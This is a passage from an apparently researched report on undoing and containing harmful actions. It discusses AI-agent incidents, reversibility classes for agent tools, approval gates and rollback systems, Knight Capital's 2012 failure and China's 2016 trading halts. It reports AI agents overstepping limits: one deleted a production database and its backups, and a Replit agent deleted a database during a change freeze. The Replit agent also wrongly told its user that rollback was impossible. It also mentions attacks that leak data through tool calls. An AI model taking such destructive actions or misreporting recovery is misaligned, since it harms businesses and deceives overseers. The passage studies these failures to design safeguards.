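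When Crane published this account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy and Railway could not say whether it could recover the rest. Railway recovered the database that Sunday, so press accounts that rely on the post and describe a permanent loss of three months of data are out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back.

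Recovering the data could not undo the disruption that weekend. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. A Simplex backup keeps the system out of the failure set, whereas undo is an attempt to bring the system back after it has entered a bad state. Whether undo is safe depends on what counts as failure. PocketOS never entered the failure set if that set contains only permanent loss of data, but it did if the set also includes rental businesses being without their booking records, and no backup could have changed that afterwards.

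Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by every route, so a deletion can be undone within two days if somebody notices in time. But the delay does not protect against destructive commands run inside a database. In the May 2026 thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover a business database after such a command had destroyed its contents. Railway replied that its safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact. The database had carried out a valid command, which Railway could not reverse. Nobody in the thread blames an agent for the command, but an agent with database access could issue the same one.

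### Sagas and compensating actions

Database engineers have worked on undo for decades. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. While a transaction runs, the database hides its changes from everyone else. Cancelling it is easy because nobody else has seen or used them.

This becomes impractical when a job takes hours, since other users may have to wait for the records it has locked. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way around the problem, which they called a saga. A saga splits a long job into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. For each step Tᵢ, a programmer also writes a compensating action Cᵢ that offsets it. The system then guarantees that one of two things happens:

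- the whole job runs: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, or
- the job stops after some step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Suppose a saga books a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Cancelling a booking may not restore the original situation. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and someone else may have failed to get a seat while the booking existed. A saga therefore only requires the compensating action to produce an acceptable state, not necessarily the original one, and somebody has to decide in advance what is acceptable. The guarantee also assumes that every compensating action will eventually succeed, an assumption that corresponds to lasting authority.

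### Outputs that have left the system

Compensation requires something to act on. A harder case arises in fault-tolerant computing, where a system regularly saves its state in a checkpoint and returns to the latest one after a crash. If someone withdraws $100 from a cash machine and the bank's computer crashes before its next checkpoint, restoring the previous checkpoint puts the $100 back in the account, but the customer still has the cash.

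A system can roll back its own state, but it cannot recall a message it has already sent to the outside world. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to hold back each output until the system has recorded enough to guarantee that it will never roll back past that output.

That is sufficient for a bank, because the withdrawal was correct and the computer only has to keep a record of it. An agent's mistakes are harder to deal with, because even a perfect record of a wrongly sent email does not help to recall it. The system has to hold the email until someone or something has judged that sending it is right. Railway's 48-hour delay treats deletion this way. However, an agent that holds every message for two days cannot take part in a conversation.

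### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

A developer can easily restore an agent's memory by deleting the last part of its context and letting it continue from an earlier point. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish this internal state, which a system can always roll back, from the state of the world, which it can only partly roll back. They sort actions into four kinds: those that change nothing in the world, such as reading a file; those that can be exactly reversed; those that can only be compensated for; and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

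Restoring an agent's memory without undoing its effects on the outside world can make things worse. If a developer returns an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. A system called ACRFence keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what the agent may retry.

Zhai and colleagues study cases where the user changes the request while the agent is working. Their rule finds the earliest action that has lasting effects and conflicts with the new request, then undoes that action and everything after it. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting over, while discarding 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

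They also prove that the rule picks the cheapest rollback point under certain assumptions, but the proof compares only plans that undo every action from a single point onward. Suppose an agent books a restaurant and then orders a cake, and the user asks for a different restaurant. The rule cancels both, although the user still wants the cake. Cancelling only the restaurant would be cheaper, but it requires knowing that the cake order does not depend on the restaurant booking.

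Their main conclusion is that better planning cannot remove the harm from an action already taken, so the only remedy is to change the tools, for example by adding ways to cancel or by postponing irreversible steps. This follows from the definitions, and it is only as useful as the labels on the actions. The experiments used simulated tools that came with labels, which real tools lack, and an agent's own opinion is a poor substitute. Vanlightly recounts a case in which an agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, during a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

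*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system with a separate verifier for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user lists what should change and what must stay the same, and the verifier checks both against fresh screenshots instead of relying on the agent's report. The interface also marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In a study with 37 people, TaskVM increased participants' trust and sense of control over recovery compared with a chat interface. The sessions with each interface replayed runs with the same outcomes, so the study didn't test whether TaskVM makes recovery succeed more often.

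### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) is the most detailed attempt to label real tools. It assigns each of 536 tools to one of five classes. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
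| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorization | 115 |

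An agent can exactly restore an earlier state only if a complete record of that state exists, the agent already has the power to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS case met only the first condition. Only Railway could restore the database, and the rental businesses had already felt the effects.

Requiring that the agent be able to restore from a backup is in tension with lasting authority, because the task policy must not be able to interfere with a backup controller. Engineers can satisfy both requirements by letting the agent copy data out of a backup but not change or delete the backup. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent's token let it delete the backups but not restore from the offsite copy.

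Waghmare and Sufi rate 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. This figure counts tools rather than actions, so the share of agents' changes that are irreversible may differ. The ratings are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

Sufi checked those drafts against a sample of 150 tools and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The check was not independent, because an AI system proposed most of the review ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. The sample also included every tool from the two smallest classes. If each class were weighted by its share of the full list, the match would be about 74%, mainly because it is easy to agree that a tool only reads.

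The draft and the review disagreed most about restorable tools, the class where undo matters most. The draft labelled 31 tools as restorable. The review kept one in that class and moved 15 to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. The classification depends largely on whether a side effect such as an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change. Until that is settled, two careful people can classify the same tool differently.

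### How often a gate would ask

Waghmare and Sufi then tested a gate that uses such classes to decide when an agent needs approval. They counted the calls at which it would have paused in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on office, banking and customer-service tasks. The gate pauses for approval before any action in classes R2 to R4. It also pauses before any call that could send data out after the agent has read some, unless the destination is on an approved list.

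In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval for 1,904 calls, more than one in five. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. A person would have to answer all these requests, and people do not always judge them correctly.

A much simpler rule, requiring approval for every action that writes and none that reads, would have caused 1,895 interruptions. The five classes therefore did not reduce the number of interruptions, but they did better at catching attacks. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have paused before all 29 of these actions, and the simple rule before 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A web address can carry stolen data, so a tool that only reads can still cause an effect that nobody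 can undo.

The researchers also simulated a gate that saves a copy of a private file before the agent adds to it, so that the addition can be undone. Of 59 such additions in the recordings, 15 qualified, and the simulation restored all 15 files exactly. But this removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the harmless runs. Most of the requests came from actions that a saved copy cannot reverse.

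### When undo erases other people's work

Even where a saved copy exists, restoring it can do new damage. In one set of experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file to remove the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases.

Two other, more careful procedures avoided this. The first restores the file only if nobody has edited it since the agent did. A colleague had edited it in all eight cases, so the procedure made no change and left the agent's mistake in place. The second, a three-way merge, compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. It succeeded in the four cases where the colleague had edited a different paragraph, and made no change in the four where both had edited the same line.

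PocketOS must have faced a version of this problem. Crane's team had switched to the three-month-old copy and had been rebuilding bookings by the time Railway recovered the database. Replacing that copy with the recovered one would have lost anything entered since the switch.

The damage can be harder to detect in databases than in files. In another test, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the recovery step deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a monitor that compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery, even though the colleague's row was gone. A good test of undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

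Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems in git. Developers save their work as a series of commits, and the standard way to undo the last one is a command that moves the branch back one commit. This works when the agent's commit is the latest. If a colleague has made another since, the command removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's. If the agent makes its commit in the middle of merging two versions, the command restores the files but loses git's record that a merge is in progress.

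Whether an action can be undone can also depend on software that the agent does not control. After someone closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, Chromium and Firefox could restore the text, but Safari could not. None of the three could restore unsaved text from a rich text editor. When the page saved its own draft after every keystroke, the text came back in all three. So "close tab" does not belong to any one class, and a monitor that receives only the tool's name will sometimes misclassify the action.

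These experiments show that a documented undo command can restore the wrong thing under ordinary conditions, such as two people working on the same project. The researchers chose small artificial examples to test particular claims, so the results do not indicate how often undo fails in practice.

### STRATUS, SagaLLM and POLAR

A person or a program still has to choose the recovery steps and run them. Three systems for language-model agents do this differently, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares their designs.

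STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. It divides a repair into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each one, and records every action on a stack. At the end of a transaction, it decides whether to keep the changes based on a single number for the severity of the failure. If it rejects them, an Undo Agent undoes the actions on the stack, starting with the most recent.

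This is close to a backup controller, with the severity score as the monitor and the Undo Agent as the recovery policy. It suits cloud repair, where engineers already measure how badly a service is failing and can reverse many changes to its settings. It is less suitable for work whose harms cannot be measured by one number. The decision to undo also comes after the actions have run, so any effect outside the system has already happened. The undo must also work, because a recovery step can add to the damage, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

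SagaLLM applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. A language model writes the compensating actions while it constructs the plan, and if a step fails, the system runs them in reverse order. Programmers therefore do not have to write an undo procedure for every possible step, which would be impossible in an open-ended domain. However, the model's compensating actions may be wrong, and no engineer has verified them in advance.

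POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, looks for the recovery steps before the action runs, and blocks the action if it cannot find them. A person first writes down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool reverses it and how completely. POLAR then searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and gives each step u a score φ(u):

- An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
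- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores w(1 − loss), where the loss stands for what compensation cannot restore, such as a fee.
- An action with an irreversible or external effect scores 0.

The score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min over steps u in π of φ(u)

POLAR allows the action if the score is at least 0.80. Suppose the author is 95% confident that a cancellation offsets a booking, and counts the cancellation fee as a 10% loss. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the booking can go ahead. If the same plan also has an external side effect, such as sending a parcel, the score falls to zero and POLAR blocks it.

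Of the three systems, POLAR comes closest to the original switching rule, which allows an action only if the backup could still recover afterwards. POLAR shows that a way to recover exists in theory, but it doesn't run the recovery steps or simulate the state after the action.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They also tested a simplified saga system based on SagaLLM. The table gives the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a small model and a larger one.

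| Agent model | Domain | No guard | Saga-style recovery | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 0.351 | 0.440 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 0.213 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-8B | Telecom | 0.030 | 0.157 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Airline | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Retail | 0.383 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Telecom | 0.327 | 0.187 | 0.267 |

Across six models and three domains, POLAR raised the reward in eight of 18 combinations, and the saga-style system raised it in seven. Both helped mainly with weaker models on airline tasks. For the two strongest models, POLAR lowered the reward on airline and retail tasks.

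In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked the tool for returning delivered goods because a return has effects outside the shop's database, even though customers are entitled to return goods. With the model gpt-oss-120B, it did so 150 times, and the average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Users may want an action that is irreversible, and a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish reversibility from severity and permission, and say that their classes should supplement judgements about these, not replace them.

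Even the airline gains may have little to do with POLAR's search for recovery steps. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking probably helped because a weak agent makes many changes that it shouldn't. The reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, so the experiment can't show that POLAR made the agents safer.

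### What the research covers

Few other projects have tried to undo agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27, about 6%, include any way to roll back decisions that the stored information affected. None reports how often recovery succeeds after that information becomes corrupted, or what resources it requires.

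The survey's 435 works include benchmarks, other surveys and some psychology papers, many of which had no reason to build a rollback mechanism. But Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count is probably not an oversight. The 27 works in that count also mix three different abilities: correcting the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. PocketOS needed the last of these, which is the rarest.

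### Where undo works

Undo works well for one part of software work, changing private data that has a version history. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, saved copies exactly restored files that nobody had edited since. Ordinary git commits could be reverted cleanly, and so could database entries whose old values the system had saved. Even when other people were also making changes, a careful procedure could remove the agent's change or refuse to act, without destroying anything.

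A coding agent can do much of its work on its own copy of a project, where nothing it does affects users until someone accepts the changes. A mistake wastes only time if the saved versions are out of the agent's reach, the agent cannot send data elsewhere, and someone notices the mistake before the saved versions expire. Under those conditions, engineers can meet the requirements for a backup fairly easily. They do not need to predict what the agent will do to the files, because its edits do not change the saved versions.

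Developers can also bring more work into this protected area. Railway's dashboard lists changes to a customer's servers, and the customer can discard any of them before approving the deployment that puts them into effect. Payments, messages to customers and published data can wait in a similar queue, but once the system releases them, people can at most compensate for the effects.

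## Knight Capital in 2012: a recovery step that increased the losses

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, caused its system to send millions of unwanted orders to stock exchanges in 45 minutes. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the code they had just installed, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million. The software was an ordinary program with no AI, and nothing in it resisted the people trying to stop it.

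The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It sent some of these trades through an automated router called SMARS, which received a customer's order (the parent order) and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might buy 300 on one exchange and 700 on another.

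The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. Knight marked orders for the programme by reusing an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. The flag had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. This did no harm as long as nobody set the flag. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reuse the flag. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

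From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system responded to some customers' orders for pre-market trading with automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight thus had a monitor that detected the fault almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade, but it was not connected to a switching rule.

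When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for each parent order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. According to the SEC's press release (2013), SMARS sent more than 4 million orders, or nearly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

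Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block any trades. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened, sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell quickly where each had come from.

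### Removing the new code

Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. SMARS kept trading while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate how much of the loss the uninstall caused.

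Uninstalling the new code spread the fault from one server to all eight. Going back to the last version that worked is a standard remedy for a bad software release, and it was a reasonable guess here because the trouble had started on the first morning that the new code handled the new orders. But the old code had been safe only because no order carried the flag, and orders with the flag kept arriving after the new code was removed. The seven good servers had handled those orders safely with the new code. They now had the same combination of old code and flagged orders that had caused the fault on the eighth.

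The old code was a backup with a good record, like the 747 control laws in Sha's Boeing example, but that record came entirely from a period when no orders carried the flag. Once flagged orders began arriving, the servers were outside the old code's safe set.

Sandeep Pokkunuri's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, published by Amazon Web Services, describes this familiar problem in systems where some servers write data in a new format and others have to read it. Engineers should update the readers first when introducing the format and change the writers back first when withdrawing it, so that old readers never receive the new data. At Knight, this would have meant stopping orders that carried the flag before restoring the old code.

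Pokkunuri also recommends introducing a new format in two separate changes, the first letting servers read it and the second having them write it, with a check in between that every server can read it. Knight's schedule separated the two changes, since installation began on 27 July and the new orders came on 1 August, but it did not include the check.

Robbie Ostrow (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, gives a similar example in the talk *Escaping Version Skew*. A rollback increases errors because it restores the old software while data in the new format is still in a shared cache, a temporary store. The old software cannot read the data and reports a failure. Knight's case was more dangerous because the old software could read the flag, so it applied the flag's old meaning and traded.

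### After the orders stopped

Disconnecting SMARS immediately would have been far better than searching for the cause while it ran, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. But disconnecting it would not have reversed the trades already made.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had accumulated about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. A firm in this position can lose money even after it stops trading. If the shares Knight owned fell by 1% and the shares it owed rose by 1%, it would lose about another $66.5 million.

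Knight also lacked the capital to wait before reducing its positions. Reuters' *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Knight held about $7 billion of stocks at one point and cut this to $4.6 billion by day's end. According to the report, regulators' capital requirements would have kept a firm with that much exposure from opening the next morning.

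Selling was expensive because Knight's own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that the orders had pushed up many share prices, and that Knight appeared to have lost the money by selling those shares back for less. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, and Knight Capital Group (2012) said it raised substantial doubt about the company's ability to stay in business. Five days after the failure, investors bought $400 million of preferred stock that they could convert into about 73% of the company.

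The other way to recover was a compensating action, cancelling the trades, but Knight could not do this itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012), the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled only trades priced at least 30% away from the opening price, which affected six stocks. An Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News (2012) says that Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the mistaken trades and did not get it. The SEC had become stricter about cancellations after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

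Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, objected that the trades were plainly an error. They were, but each trade also had someone on the other side who had done nothing wrong and might already have acted on it. Goldman Sachs was luckier after a similar mistake in 2013, when a configuration error sent out options orders priced at $1 and about 1.5 million contracts changed hands within minutes. The SEC notes that exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of those trades under their rules on obvious errors. In both cases, how much the firm could undo depended on rules set by others.

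### Limits before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of accident, the market access rule, which it adopted in 2010. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011. It requires brokers to have controls designed to reject any order that would put the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The controls must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", which gives them something like a backup controller's lasting authority.

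In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained why firms must check orders automatically before sending them. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The check also has to count the orders a firm has sent, not only those that exchanges have already carried out.

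In its simplest form, the check needs three numbers. Let C be the value of the firm's positions plus all its waiting orders, w the value of the next order, and L the limit. The firm sends the order only if

C + w ≤ L

If C starts at or below L, it stays there, because the check rejects any order that would raise C above L. C already counts every waiting order, so it does not rise when one goes through. Each order is valued at its agreed price, so later price changes do not affect C. An order with no price limit would need a cautious estimate. The check requires an accurate record of the firm's own orders, but no model of how the market will behave.

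The rule can do without such a model because its failure set is defined by committing more than L, rather than by losing more than a certain amount. Only the firm's own orders can increase its commitments, so refusing the next order always works. Refusal would not be a reliable backup against losses, because the shares the firm already holds can still fall.

The disadvantage is that limiting commitments does not cap losses. A firm cannot lose more on shares it has bought than it paid for them, but its loss on a short sale has no upper bound, since the price can keep rising. Whoever chooses L must still roughly estimate how far prices might move. But they can do this in advance and leave a wide margin, which is much easier than predicting the market during an emergency.

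Some brokers objected that their strategies cancel most orders before anyone trades with them, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC agreed to let firms discount waiting orders if a reasonable model shows that few will go through. This makes the limit depend on a model of the market again. A firm that counts waiting orders at a tenth of their value can place $10 million of them under a $1 million limit, and if they all go through, it ends up at ten times the limit. The SEC therefore expects such firms to keep checking their models.

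Knight had the numbers for such a check but did not connect them to its orders. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second. A firm-wide limit would have needed to be much higher to allow normal business, but even a $500 million limit would have stopped the orders in less than four minutes.

A simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, since SMARS never needs to buy 2,000 shares for a customer who wants 1,000. Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders came before SMARS, and the 212 orders that entered it were not erroneous. The counter that should have stopped Power Peg was part of the software that failed, whereas a Simplex design keeps the monitor separate.

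A limit on the whole firm's commitments also works without a list of possible faults. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A firm-wide limit applies to both the 2011 fault and the 2012 fault, which nobody had thought of.

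The rule did not protect Knight because the firm did not follow it. Knight's compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

### Limits for AI agents

A company can limit an AI agent in the same way, for example by giving it a prepaid card with $500 on it. The limit holds whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as all its spending goes through the card and it cannot add money. Knight's failure does not show whether such a limit would hold against a highly capable agent, because SMARS did not search for ways around any limit.

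Limits work best when harm builds up through many small actions, as it did at Knight, and do little when a single action can cause the harm. At PocketOS, a limit of one deletion a day would still have let the agent delete the production database.

The failed rollback is more directly relevant to agents because it did not depend on the software being sophisticated. A recovery policy that restores an earlier version can make the same mistake if other parts of the system or its environment have changed since that version last worked. The accident shows that a recovery step needs its own check before it runs, even when it only restores something familiar. It does not show how often such failures happen, because it is a single case that became famous for how badly it went.

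Separate limits also do not control what many firms or agents do together, which is the purpose of a market-wide halt.

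## China's 2016 trading halts: a stop rule that traders anticipated

A market-wide trading halt, often called a circuit breaker, suspends trading in all shares when a stock index moves by a preset percentage in one day. US exchanges introduced them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, to give people time to check the news and their own positions. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares the crashes that halts are meant to contain with bank runs. In such a crash, people sell because they expect others to sell, and prices spiral downwards.

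A trading halt is a backup controller for a whole market. The task policy is everybody's buying and selling, the failure set contains these downward spirals, and the monitor tracks the index. The backup's only action is to stop trading. Some of the six conditions are easy to meet because everyone can see the index, and the exchange has lasting authority since it can refuse to match any order. It is much harder to predict what traders will do when they see a halt coming.

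### Four trading days

Chinese share prices soared in early 2015 and then crashed. The CSI 300, an index covering about 70% of the market's value, fell by 45% between June and August. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a halt rule that took effect on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

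The index hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. The halt times come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, and the middle column adds the 15-minute pause.

| Day | Index down 5% | Trading resumes | Index down 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | 13:12 | 13:27 | 13:33 |
| Thursday 7 January | 9:42 | 9:57 | 9:58 |

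After the pause on Monday, the market took less than seven minutes to fall the remaining two percentage points. On Thursday it took about one minute. Trading that day opened at 9:30 and lasted 13 minutes in total.

On Tuesday the CSRC was still defending the rule, saying the market needed time to adapt, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*. It suspended the rule late on Thursday. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls the rule the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), CSRC spokesman Deng Ge says that the halts were not the main reason for the slump,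 but that their negative effect had outweighed the positive one.

Shareholders had another reason to sell that week. After the 2015 crash, the authorities had banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling for six months. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that this ban was due to expire on Friday 8 January, and that some analysts expected sales of more than a trillion yuan. Anyone who believed them had a good reason to sell first, even without a halt rule.

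### The magnet effect

The case against the rule is that it pushed the market towards the thresholds that triggered a halt. Shareholders who fear being locked in sell before the halt, and their sales bring it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, in which investors who need to trade normally spread their trades over time but trade sooner when a halt seems close.

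A small model shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance of a halt before a shareholder can sell, L the cost of being locked in, and c the discount the shareholder has to accept to sell immediately. L and c are percentages of the value of the shares. The shareholder sells now if

pL > c

L is high for someone who has to repay a loan this afternoon and low for someone saving for retirement. Suppose there are 100 shareholders in three groups, the discount is 1%, and each sale raises p by one percentage point.

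| Shareholders | Cost of being locked in (L) | They sell if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 6% | 16.7% |
| 70 | 3% | 33.3% |

A difference of two percentage points in the starting value of p can determine whether trading halts. If p starts at 8%, nobody sells and it stays at 8%. If it starts at 10%, the first ten shareholders sell, which raises it to 20%. That is enough to make the next twenty sell, which raises it to 40%, and then everybody else sells too, triggering a halt.

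Even at 8%, whether shareholders stay calm depends on what they expect. If each shareholder thinks the other 99 are about to sell, each regards a halt as certain. Being locked in would cost at least 3% and selling costs only 1%, so they all sell and trigger the halt, even though the prices, the people and the rule are the same as in the calm case.

Buyers can slow or stop the process by demanding a larger discount on hurried sales. Suppose the first ten sales push the discount up to 2%. The second group now sells only if p is above 33.3%, but p is only 20%, so the selling stops. The magnet effect continues only if sales raise the chance of a halt quickly enough to outweigh the growing discount.

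The model may also explain why China's second threshold was more dangerous than its first. A 15-minute pause does most shareholders little harm, but the 7% halt would stop them from selling until the next day, so L was higher. When trading resumed after the pause, the market was only two percentage points from that halt, and traders had just had 15 minutes to think about it. Analysts and investors complained at the time that the thresholds were too low and too close together.

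More realistic models give similar results. In the equilibrium model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), volatility and trading both rise sharply as the market approaches the threshold. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a halt rule for falling markets also tends to lower prices, which makes a halt more likely still. Even so, halts in the 2024 model can make investors either better or worse off overall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt that depends on volatility instead of price, and calculates that this would weaken the effect.

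### Evidence from China and the United States

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect in the prices of stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date. They divided the four trading days into one-minute intervals and excluded those after each day's first halt, which left 624. They then tested whether three things became more common or more intense as the CSI 300 approached the 5% threshold.

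The first was falling prices, but the futures were no more likely to fall when a halt was close. Even in the minutes nearest the threshold, they fell only about half the time. The second was ordinary volatility, which also did not rise significantly.

The third was jumps, meaning price changes too sudden for recent volatility to explain. For the main futures contract, each percentage point that the index moved towards the threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was 1.6%. In a comparison period without the halt rule, when the index also fell far enough to have triggered a halt, the distance to the 5% level made no significant difference. Trading volume also rose before the halts, while the supply of waiting orders did not, which is consistent with traders rushing to leave the market.

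But the result is fragile. It rests on ten jumps, and the statistical model that explains them has fifteen variables. The link was also significant for a second index but not for a third. The jumps averaged 0.21%, so even if all ten had been downward, they would total only about 2%, compared with two falls of 5%. Jian and colleagues also left out the minutes after the first halt, so their test does not cover the fall from 5% to 7%, where the model predicts the strongest effect.

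Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025), Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for China's daily price limits on individual shares. The type of rule matters for the model because a price limit, unlike a halt, still allows trades within the permitted range, so a shareholder is less certain of being locked in.

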